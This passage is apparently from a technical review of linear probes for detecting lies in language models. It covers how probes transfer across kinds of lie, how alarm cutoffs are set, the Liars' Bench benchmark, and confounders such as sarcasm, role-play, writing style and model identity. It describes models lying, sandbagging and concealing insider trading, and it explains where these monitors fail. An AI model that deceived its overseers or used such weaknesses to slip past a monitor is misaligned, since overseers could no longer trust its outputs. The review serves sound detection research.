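A single direction can detect two kinds of lie even if the model represents them separately. Suppose fabrications have the activation (1,0), misleading omissions (0,1) and honest replies (0,0). With equal numbers of fabrications and omissions, the difference of means is (0.5,0.5). Both kinds of lie then score 0.5 and honest replies score 0, so the probe detects every lie. If the training data contain only fabrications, the direction is (1,0), and omissions score 0, like honest replies, so the probe misses them.

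Real models show a similar pattern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that logistic-regression probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts or events in fiction, transferred well to other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, where true statements counted as lies because they broke that expectation. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Poor transfer from one kind to another is therefore weak evidence against a general detector. Even if a general detector works, that is only weak evidence that the model has one general representation of lying.

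The angle between two probes can also be misleading, because two directions can be far apart and still rank replies in almost the same order. The study compared probes using a version of cosine similarity that takes the covariance of the test data into account, which is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Natarajan and colleagues found that six of their 16 specific probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average score correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeit evidence didn't group with any other.

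A middle position is that different kinds of deception share a few dimensions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on Roleplaying with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The full probe scored 0.606. Restricting it to about 14 principal components of the training activations, chosen using labelled sandbagging examples, raised the score to 0.832. The score was only 0.662 when another model chose the components from descriptions of the training examples alone, so the useful dimensions are hard to find without examples of the target behaviour.

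A simple approach for a difference-in-means probe is to average over many instructions, so that the peculiarities of each one partly cancel. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) subtracted the mean activation for 7 honest roles, such as a fact-checker, from the mean for 8 deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. Because the model is assigned a role in both classes, the effect of role-playing itself should largely cancel. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the resulting direction transferred to some extent to five unseen deception datasets. The direction can still include any style that the deceptive roles share, such as the guarded language of public relations.

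## Thresholds and transfer to new kinds of lie: Liars' Bench

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which measure how well a probe ranks lies above honest answers. A monitor also needs a cutoff, because it has to flag or pass each response individually. If every score in a new setting falls below the cutoff, the probe will never raise an alarm, even if its ranking is almost perfect.

### Four ways to set the cutoff

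The midpoint between the two class means needs only the labelled data that produced the direction. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) recommends it because the cutoff then doesn't favour whichever class has more training examples. But the midpoint gives the fewest errors only under certain conditions. As *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) points out, the scores have to be equally spread in both classes, and lies have to be as common as honest answers. If the scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $s$, the class averages are $m_h$ and $m_d$, and a share $\pi$ of responses are lies, the cutoff with the fewest errors is

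$$c = \frac{m_h + m_d}{2} + \frac{s^2}{m_d - m_h}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Suppose the averages are 3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. The midpoint catches 93% of lies and flags 7% of honest answers. If only 1 response in 1,000 is a lie, the second term moves the cutoff up by 2.3 standard deviations, to a point above the average lie. That cutoff catches only about 21% of lies. (This counts a missed lie and a false alarm as equally bad, which they may not be.)

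The second rule is to flag anything with a probability above 0.5, the usual default for logistic regression. The probability depends on the mix of examples in the training data, so if half of them were lies, the cutoff is right when half of all responses are lies. A difference-in-means score isn't a probability, though the logistic function can convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The 0.5 rule then flags every positive score. On centred data with equally large classes, this cutoff is the midpoint again. Without centring, it may be meaningless. All six activations in the first worked example have positive raw scores, so the rule would flag all six.

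The third rule sets the cutoff without using any lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow Apollo Research in running the model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, and choosing the cutoff that flags 1% of the responses. The fourth rule sets the cutoff in the same way, but uses honest answers from the setting the probe will monitor. This takes more work because somebody has to collect those answers and confirm that they are honest.

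This table uses the bell curves above to show how each rule performs when a new setting shifts all the scores equally, for example because its prompts are more formal. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then recall. The AUROC is 0.98 in every column.

| Cutoff | No shift | Scores rise by 2 standard deviations | Scores fall by 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 7% / 93% | 69% / over 99% | under 0.1% / 31% |
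| 1% of ordinary responses | 1% / 75% | 37% / over 99% | under 0.1% / 9% |
| 1% of honest answers in the new setting | 1% / 75% | 1% / 75% | 1% / 75% |

Shifts in both directions occur in real models. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built several difference-in-means directions for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer. Across five datasets of lies, its Alpaca cutoff flagged an average of 23% of honest answers instead of the intended 1%.

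On one of those datasets, a logistic-regression probe had the opposite problem. Its AUROC was 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at its Alpaca cutoff. A difference of means between deceptive and honest roles, similar to Mahadik and Skapars's, had an AUROC of 0.912 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a probe that flags nothing scores 0.500.

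Alpaca is also a curated collection, and real users write differently, so a cutoff that looks well calibrated on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false-positive rate on real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes this point about detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Choosing the cutoff from honest answers in the same setting fixes the false-positive rate but doesn't necessarily make the probe useful. With such cutoffs, the direction from deceptive and honest roles caught an average of 47% of lies across the five datasets at a 1% false-positive rate, and 77% at 10%. The 47% was the best result at the 1% level among six detectors tested on four models. The same kind of direction caught 14% of lies on a Mistral model and 2% on a Qwen model. With the Alpaca cutoff on Llama, it had caught 41% of lies and flagged 3% of honest answers.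 So most of the misses occurred because the lies' scores overlapped with those of the highest-scoring honest answers, and changing the cutoff can't remove that overlap.

The choice of pooling also affects an alarm with a fixed cutoff more than it affects AUROC. When Al Zami and colleagues scored each response by its highest-scoring token instead of the average over tokens, this direction's AUROC rose only from 0.899 to 0.910. Recall at the Alpaca cutoff rose from 41% to 55%, with a smaller rise in false positives.

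A small change in how researchers calculate the cutoff can greatly change recall. Apollo had reported that its logistic-regression probe detected 96% of the lies in Roleplaying. Its code set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of all token scores on Alpaca, although the probe scored each response by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues set the cutoff using the averages, recall fell to 73.2%. The drop is surprising because token scores usually vary more than averages, which should make a token-based cutoff stricter. One possible explanation is that short responses, which contribute few tokens, had some of the highest averages.

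A low false-positive rate also takes a lot of honest examples to establish. Suppose the cutoff is the highest of $m$ honest scores. The true false-positive rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores missed the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, researchers need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this formula to show that guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent honest examples, and a 1% rate requires 299. The guarantee holds only if future honest responses resemble those examples. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Cutoffs intended for a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. One monitor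 had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at a cutoff intended for a 5% false-positive rate.

### When lies are rare

Test sets for deception probes often contain about as many lies as honest responses, but lies are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 1 in 1,000 is a lie, and the probe has 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 50 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest responses, so only about 1 in 21 flagged responses is a lie.

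| Share of lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 900 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 999 | 5% |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in every row. For half the alarms in the last row to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.05%. By the formula above, establishing that rate would require about 6,000 honest examples, and the Alpaca set used by Al Zami and colleagues has 2,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case for defences against impersonation. If 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and a defence stops 90% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate interactions, then 47.4% of the interactions it stops are attacks.

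Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. If it automatically blocks the response, the probe blocks about 20 honest answers for each lie it blocks. If it sends the response to a slower and more accurate check, that check handles 1,049 responses instead of 100,000, and those include half the lies.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If the false-positive rate is 1% per response and errors are independent, a task with ten honest responses has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm.

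### How Liars' Bench identifies a lie

A threshold or direction that works on one kind of lie may fail on another, so researchers need to test probes on several kinds. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open models generated the responses: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B.

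| Dataset | How the model lies |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive when a user asks whether a statement is correct |
| Convincing game | Tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Insider trading | Lies about trading on inside information |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question |
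| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question |
| Soft trigger | Answers true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt starts with a certain kind of phrase |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender |

In the last two datasets, the models have had extra training to make them lie.

The benchmark counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise. It takes a model's belief to be what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In the harm-pressure choice dataset, for example, the model must first answer the question correctly under several harmless phrasings. If it then answers wrongly when the prompt suggests a harmful purpose, the benchmark labels the answer a lie. Requiring correct answers first excludes most cases in which the model doesn't know the answer.

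Cooney and colleagues object that a model can hold a belief in one context without being aware of it in another. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may just have learned the wrong answers as a reflex. They have similar doubts about the gender secret. When they gave one of the benchmark's models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly, it treated the user as male, as it had been trained to, 49% of the time. The 49% is hard to interpret, because even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reveal it on every such task.

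Their other concern is the answer key for the harm-pressure choice questions. They used a model without the usual restrictions on hazardous topics to check Llama's part of the dataset. Its answer differed from the marked one for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The effect on the lie labels is uncertain, because a model that consistently gives a mistaken answer and then changes it under pressure may still be contradicting its own belief.

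### A difference-in-means probe on four of the datasets

Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested seven kinds of detector on four of these datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026). The main experiment used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of lies, limited for this comparison to outright fabrications and clear truths. The researchers averaged the activations over each test response and flagged the response if the probability was above 0.5.

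They took activations at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. Each cell below gives the result at the shallower layer, then the deeper one.

| Dataset | Difference of means, AUROC | Difference of means, recall | Logistic regression, AUROC | Logistic regression, recall | Upper bound, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
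| Gender secret | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Both probes did worse than chance on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.41 for the difference of means and 0.47 for logistic regression. The upper bound averaged 0.93. The knowledge reports lowered the probes' averages most, because most of the lies there are denials of knowledge, which both probes score as more honest than the truthful answers.

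On harm-pressure choice, the two probes ranked the responses about equally well at the shallower layer, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64, but the difference-of-means probe caught none of the lies and the logistic regression probe caught 96%. This gap must come mostly from where the cutoff fell among the scores.

The 96% is less impressive because the probe must also have flagged at least a third of the honest answers. Every lie that the probe flags scores above every honest answer that it doesn't flag. If the false-positive rate is $f$, these pairs make up $0.96(1-f)$ of all pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC must be at least that high. Since the AUROC was 0.64, $f$ must be at least 1/3. By the same argument, the difference-of-means probe flagged at least 36% of the honest answers when it caught 97% of the lies in the convincing game.

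Moving the cutoff would not make either probe work well on harm-pressure choice. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.62 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most 0.59, and a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch about 3% of lies. Both the ranking and the cutoff failed there, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. At the deeper layer, where the AUROC is 0.31, moving the cutoff can't help.

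The upper bound gives some indication of what causes the fault in the ranking. It comes from a logistic-regression probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half. The researchers add the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the response, fill in the answer "No", and use the activation at the last token instead of activations from the response itself. The upper bound therefore differs from the difference-in-means test in the tokens, the kind of probe and the training data.

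A second detector separates these explanations because it also used logistic regression on that last token, but the researchers trained it on their general training data instead of the test dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.41, the same as for the difference of means, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.93 comes from training on the test dataset. The activations contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers, but the direction learned from other lies doesn't capture it.

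Some of this information may concern surface features, as with the probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on their evaluation datasets. The 0.93 is a ceiling for separating these particular responses, and the ceiling for a general deception probe might be much lower.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on more kinds of lie improves transfer. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on one of six datasets at a time and tested them on the other five, with an average AUROC of 0.732. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, by contrast, training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option for any dataset. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues on dozens of models, and median balanced accuracy fell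 from 0.84 to 0.81.

A difference of means can score much higher than 0.41 on the same Mistral model. At the middle layer, the direction from deceptive and honest roles scored 0.61 on harm-pressure choice and 0.79 on knowledge reports. The knowledge reports are not a fully independent test, because Al Zami and colleagues added roles that involve denying knowledge after an earlier version had failed on those reports.

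### Keeping only some of the components

Another approach is to keep the training data and remove the parts of the direction that don't transfer. One way to divide it up is by the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular to one another. For a difference-in-means probe, keeping a set $S$ of components $v_i$ just means deleting the rest of $d$:

$$d_S = \sum_{i \in S} (d \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

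In the earlier example with denials, $d$ was (1,3), and an honest denial scored far above a lie without one. The first principal component of those replies is about (0.12, 0.99), which is almost entirely wording, and it accounts for 98% of the variance. The second is about (0.99, −0.12), which is almost entirely deception. If the probe keeps only the second component, every lie scores above zero and every honest reply scores zero or less, even if denials become more common among the honest replies.

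The difficulty is knowing which components to keep. Choosing the one with the most variance, or the one with the largest share of $d$, would have kept the component that represents wording and discarded the one that represents deception.

Yoo and Skapars chose the components for their logistic-regression probe from the first 100 components of the Roleplaying activations. For each target dataset, they started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They always fitted the probe's weights on Roleplaying and measured the final AUROC on held-out target examples.

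The full probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on an AI trader's reports about insider trading. Using about 15 selected components raised this to 0.929, close to the 0.936 of a probe trained on those reports. On sandbagging, the improvement described earlier brought the probe within 0.04 of the 0.869 scored by a probe trained on sandbagging. The full probe already scored 0.874 on a third dataset, also about insider trading, which left little room for improvement.

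The two simple rules that fail in the denial example also failed here. Keeping the components with the most variance worked only on the third, easy dataset. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe did about as well as the full probe, which suggests the probe relied mostly on features specific to Roleplaying.

Selecting components with labelled target examples has limited practical use, since anyone who has such examples could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore also tried a method that needs none. They had a language model read the Roleplaying examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC on the insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to label-based selection. On sandbagging, the same method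 closed only 25% of the gap.

Nobody appears to have tried this selection on a difference-in-means deception probe, although it would be simpler there because the weights need no refitting. Choosing a threshold would still be a problem. Deleting components changes every score, so the probe would need a new threshold, and the honest answers used to set it would still have to resemble those the probe will score in use.

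## Honest text that resembles deception

In most tests so far, the honest examples were plain answers to the same kinds of question as the lies. People also ask chatbots for sarcasm, fiction and lines for a play, which can all contain falsehoods without deceiving anyone. If a probe flags such text, it may be responding to something that accompanied deception in its training data. Several experiments from 2026 test for this by making honest text resemble a lie, or by changing the wording without changing the label.

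### Sarcasm, games and rehearsed lines

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Apollo Research's logistic-regression probes on text that is openly false or merely repeats a lie. Apollo had trained one on instruction pairs and the other on Roleplaying, both with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest, so every alarm counts as a false positive. The ranges below cover both probes.

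| Test set | What the model has to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Complete a fact with the ironic opposite of the truth | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Complete a fact wrongly as part of a game | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual | Say something contrary to fact | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speak a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Complete a fact as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% (instruction pairs), 96% (Roleplaying) |
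| Alien | Complete a fact as a visitor from another planet would | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Reword a liar's line | Below 36% |
| Translation | Translate a liar's line into Spanish | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive and may instead respond to role-play, false statements or text related to deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) had already raised the possibility that probes respond to text related to deception.

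The medieval peasant is the most informative case because he believes the false things he says, and nothing in the prompt asks for a falsehood. The instruction-pair probe almost never flags him, while the Roleplaying probe nearly always does. This would be expected if the first probe responds to being told to say something untrue and the second responds to false statements made in character. The alien is a weaker test because, in the printed example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

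Recital and translation both repeat a liar's words, but only recital reliably triggers the probes. The prompt's vocabulary alone can't explain the difference, since the printed translation prompt contains the word "deception". The translations and paraphrases may score lower because they include honest commentary, such as a closing note on the translation's tone. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole response, so this commentary would lower the average.

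### Which alarms a difference of means would share

These were logistic-regression probes, so the rates don't apply directly to difference-in-means probes. But we can work out from the training data which features a difference of means would contain.

In the instruction pairs, the intention to mislead always comes with a request for something untrue, so neither method can separate the two. Requests for sarcasm or wrong answers also ask for something untrue, so a difference-in-means probe would probably produce the same false positives on them.

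In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers both come from characters, so taking the difference of means cancels role-play itself but not falsehood or any style typical of excuses. The recital set reuses lines that Roleplaying labels deceptive, so a difference-in-means probe would probably fail there too. It could also produce other false alarms because it has no covariance correction.

A small example shows why a probe can mistake sarcasm for deception. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 when a statement is deliberately false, the second is 1 when the speaker intends to mislead, and each is otherwise 0. A plain honest answer is then (0,0), a lie is (3,1) and a sarcastic answer is (3,0). Training on plain honest answers and lies gives the difference-in-means direction (3,1). Plain answers score 0, sarcastic answers 9 and lies 10, so the midpoint cutoff of 5 flags every sarcastic answer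 as deceptive. With equal noise in both coordinates, logistic regression would find the same direction.

The direction still contains some information about the intention to mislead. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the AUROC is 0.99 for lies against plain answers and 0.59 for lies against sarcasm. A probe with a false-positive rate near 100% may rank lies above sarcasm well or not at all, depending on how much higher the lies score. Gupta and colleagues report only the rates, so their test shows that these probes would be poor alarms for this kind of text, but it doesn't rule out a deception signal.

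### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

Gupta and colleagues count the errors of a model playing a medieval peasant as honest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety, because users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Flagging only 4% of the peasant's statements would therefore be a success under the first definition and a failure under the second.

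The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each question had a correct answer from the default assistant and a false one from one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could separate the classes by detecting the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer differed between the classes.

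They also built three tests in which a suspected confounder works against the correct ranking:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt shows wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to state it.
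- In the compliance test, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table shows AUROCs for six of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The first two are differences between the activations for a single "yes" and a single "no", and the rest use logistic regression.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
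|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Roleplaying | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

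The instruction-pair probe scores 0.862 when the two answers follow different prompts, but below chance when both follow the same prompt. Much of its earlier success must therefore have come from the difference between prompts.

Anthropic's question about being helpful, which worked so well on the sleeper agents, gives a direction that is nearly useless here and ranks almost every pair in the compliance test backwards. The question about being deceptive seems to do better on compliance, but only with the sign Apollo chose based on what had worked in its own experiments. With that sign, the probe ranks the answers in the persona data mostly backwards. Reversing the sign turns each AUROC into one minus its value, giving 0.804 with separate prompts, 0.345 with the same prompt and 0.044 on compliance. With the sign reversed, both yes/no directions seem to score breaking an instruction as lying.

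These two probes are the most direct evidence here about activation differences, but each uses only one pair of texts. A direction averaged over hundreds of varied examples could behave quite differently.

### Templates and styles

Changing the format of responses can change how a probe ranks them, even when the labels stay the same. In a September 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, logistic-regression probes trained on Roleplaying scored 912 responses from Apollo's sandbagging data. Each response appeared once in its original form and once as a fixed sentence giving the same multiple-choice answer. In both training and testing, one probe averaged over all response tokens and another averaged over the last four.

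| Tokens averaged | Original AUROC | Template AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. A researcher who used only one of these pooling rules could conclude that the template helps or that it hurts, depending on which rule they used. Neither probe works on the templated answers, since both AUROCs are below 0.5.

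The template changed the formatting but also removed the reasoning in which the model had decided to underperform, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The labels are also confounded with the source of the questions. Most of the deceptive answers came from questions about hazardous knowledge and most of the honest ones from a general-knowledge test, so the source alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source separately, although one source had only 21 deceptive examples and the other only 29 honest ones.

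Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how writing style affects deception probes. Kumar trained logistic-regression probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on neutral text. Across eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

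If activations were sums of features, and a style added the same amount to honest and deceptive replies, every score in that style would shift equally and the AUROC within the style would not change, for either kind of probe. The collapse in AUROC means that style also changes how far apart honest and deceptive replies lie along the direction, or adds a lot of variation to the scores.

Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. So the activations still contained enough information to separate the classes, but the original training data was too narrow to train a probe that used it. A difference-in-means probe might also improve, since it would average the contrast over several styles, but the published experiment used logistic regression.

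Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, because a classifier restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That score isn't evidence against the difference of means, which can point in a very different direction from the first component. The logistic-regression probe that scored 0.998 itself uses a single direction.

### Paraphrases and the identity of the model

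In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) created the two classes by training rather than by prompting. For each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, she trained one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. Logistic-regression probes separated the two copies' activations with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. On questions from seven school and university subjects, the AUROC was still above 0.99 for four of the five models and was 0.91 for the smallest.

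Rewording the TruthfulQA questions hurt the probe's performance far more. On 106 held-out questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model, whether the questions were reworded by changing a few words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording of the training questions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first result, because questions on a new subject also have new wording. It is also odd that replacing a few words hurt the probe's performance as much as translating the whole question twice. Zolfaghari mentions a possible cause. She lost access to the original computing setup, so the copies of the models used for the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from the originals. If so, the probe may have failed because the models had changed.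 Scoring the same 106 questions in their original wording, with the same copies, would show whether the new wording or the changed models caused the failure.

The study's most useful control supports this suspicion. Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Each round of fine-tuning evidently changes the activations in its own way, so a probe can separate an "honest" model from a "dishonest" one without detecting honesty. The direction separating the control copies was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine below 0.05. But the honest and dishonest copies would have their own fine-tuning difference unrelated to honesty, which this comparison does not measure.

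The same problem can occur in detectors that don't use activations. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, studied sandbagging detectors that classify embeddings, which are vectors summarising a text. The detector caught 89% of the deceptive responses (95% interval 82 to 94%) when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but 2% (0 to 8%) when all the text came from the same model. It could also separate one model's honest responses from another's, so it had learned which model wrote the text.

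A difference of means cannot separate deception from other features that consistently differ between the lies and the honest replies. If all the lies come from one model and all the honest replies from another, $d$ contains the entire average difference between the two models, however many examples the researchers collect.

### How much better training data can fix

Some of these failures disappear with better training data. Von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe to remove the confounders they had found. Its training data is one-third simple affirmative statements, one-third negated statements, and one-third yes/no questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. For those questions, the false answer both follows the instruction and is more probable.

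The probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, since it trained on data with the same reversals. Its scores on the character data are more informative, because it never trained on characters. Across all three models, it was the only probe whose AUROC stayed at 0.900 or above under both kinds of prompt. However, it detects false statements, so it might well flag sarcasm and recited lies, as its designers' definition arguably requires.

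A difference of means would gain less from the same data. If a reply scores +1 for following the prompt and −1 for not following it, true statements average (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 and false ones −1/3. The gap in compliance is therefore 2/3, compared with 2 without the yes/no questions, so the difference of means would keep a third of the compliance feature, assuming that compliance is equally strong in all three formats. Logistic regression can remove all of it, because the data include true statements that don't follow the prompt and false ones that do. The difference of means would cancel compliance only if half of the data reversed the association between truth and compliance.

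The same thing happens in the sarcasm example if half the honest examples are now sarcastic. Logistic regression can find (0,1), which ignores falsehood, but the difference of means becomes (1.5,1). Sarcasm then scores 4.5, above the midpoint cutoff of 3.875, so the probe still flags it. The difference of means becomes (0,1) only if half the deceptive examples are also replaced with misleading true statements, so that falsehood is equally common in both classes.

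An earlier experiment on Mistral-7B found a similar contrast between the methods. A lie detector built from facts and lies also flagged fiction, correct computer code and sentences such as "I don't have personal preferences". Adding stories to the honest class stopped the false alarms on fiction for a logistic regression probe. It didn't work for a mass-mean probe, probably because the large stylistic differences between stories and lies dominated the average. With logistic regression, the improvement on fiction didn't carry over to reasoning questions.

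Training on more realistic lies may not solve the problem either. Anthropic collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, which are far more flexible than a linear probe.

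Von Klinski and colleagues expect there are confounders they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, the newest model they tested, a probe used with the question "Did you lie?" after each answer was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Controls for a convincing study

Deleting a suspicious cue is a common check, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Probing is not enough*, an audit of safety probes, tested a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The audit concludes that the probe was detecting the tag. But the model also relied on the tag to tell that it was being monitored, so a probe that tracked the model's belief perfectly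 would have fallen to 0.50 as well. Giving the model the same information in different words would show whether the probe detects the tag or the belief.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a study of a difference-in-means deception probe should include these controls:

- Put the honest and deceptive replies after the same prompt in at least one test, and take both from the same model.
- Build a second probe from two sets of honest replies that differ in model, prompt or source. If it separates them as well as the deception probe separates lies, the deception result needs another explanation.
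- Measure how often and how strongly each suspected confounder occurs in the two classes, since a few counterexamples aren't enough for a difference of means.
- Test honest sarcasm, fiction, recitals and translations. Report the false-positive rate at the cutoff the alarm would use, and the AUROC of real lies against these texts.
- State in advance whether a role-played falsehood counts as deception.
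- Reword the cues, questions and replies, and score the original versions with the same model and probe for comparison.
- Compare the probe with classifiers that use only the text, its length or the source of the question.
- Keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. Zolfaghari found that duplicate activations on both sides had inflated her fine-tuning control.
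- Fix the layer, the pooling rule and the sign of the direction before looking at the test labels, and report results for more than one pooling rule.
- Run logistic regression and the difference of means on the same activations, so that a failure of the training data isn't mistaken for a failure of one method.
- If the study claims that the model uses the direction, steer with it and with random directions of the same length, and check that the text stays fluent. In Zolfaghari's steering test, many of the sampled outputs broke down into repeated words, so the measured change in wrong answers meant little.

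## Lies and honest denials in the same words

The most direct way to rule out wording as an explanation is to compare lies and honest replies with identical wording. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. Al Zami and colleagues used this to test several difference-in-means directions on the knowledge reports in Liars' Bench.

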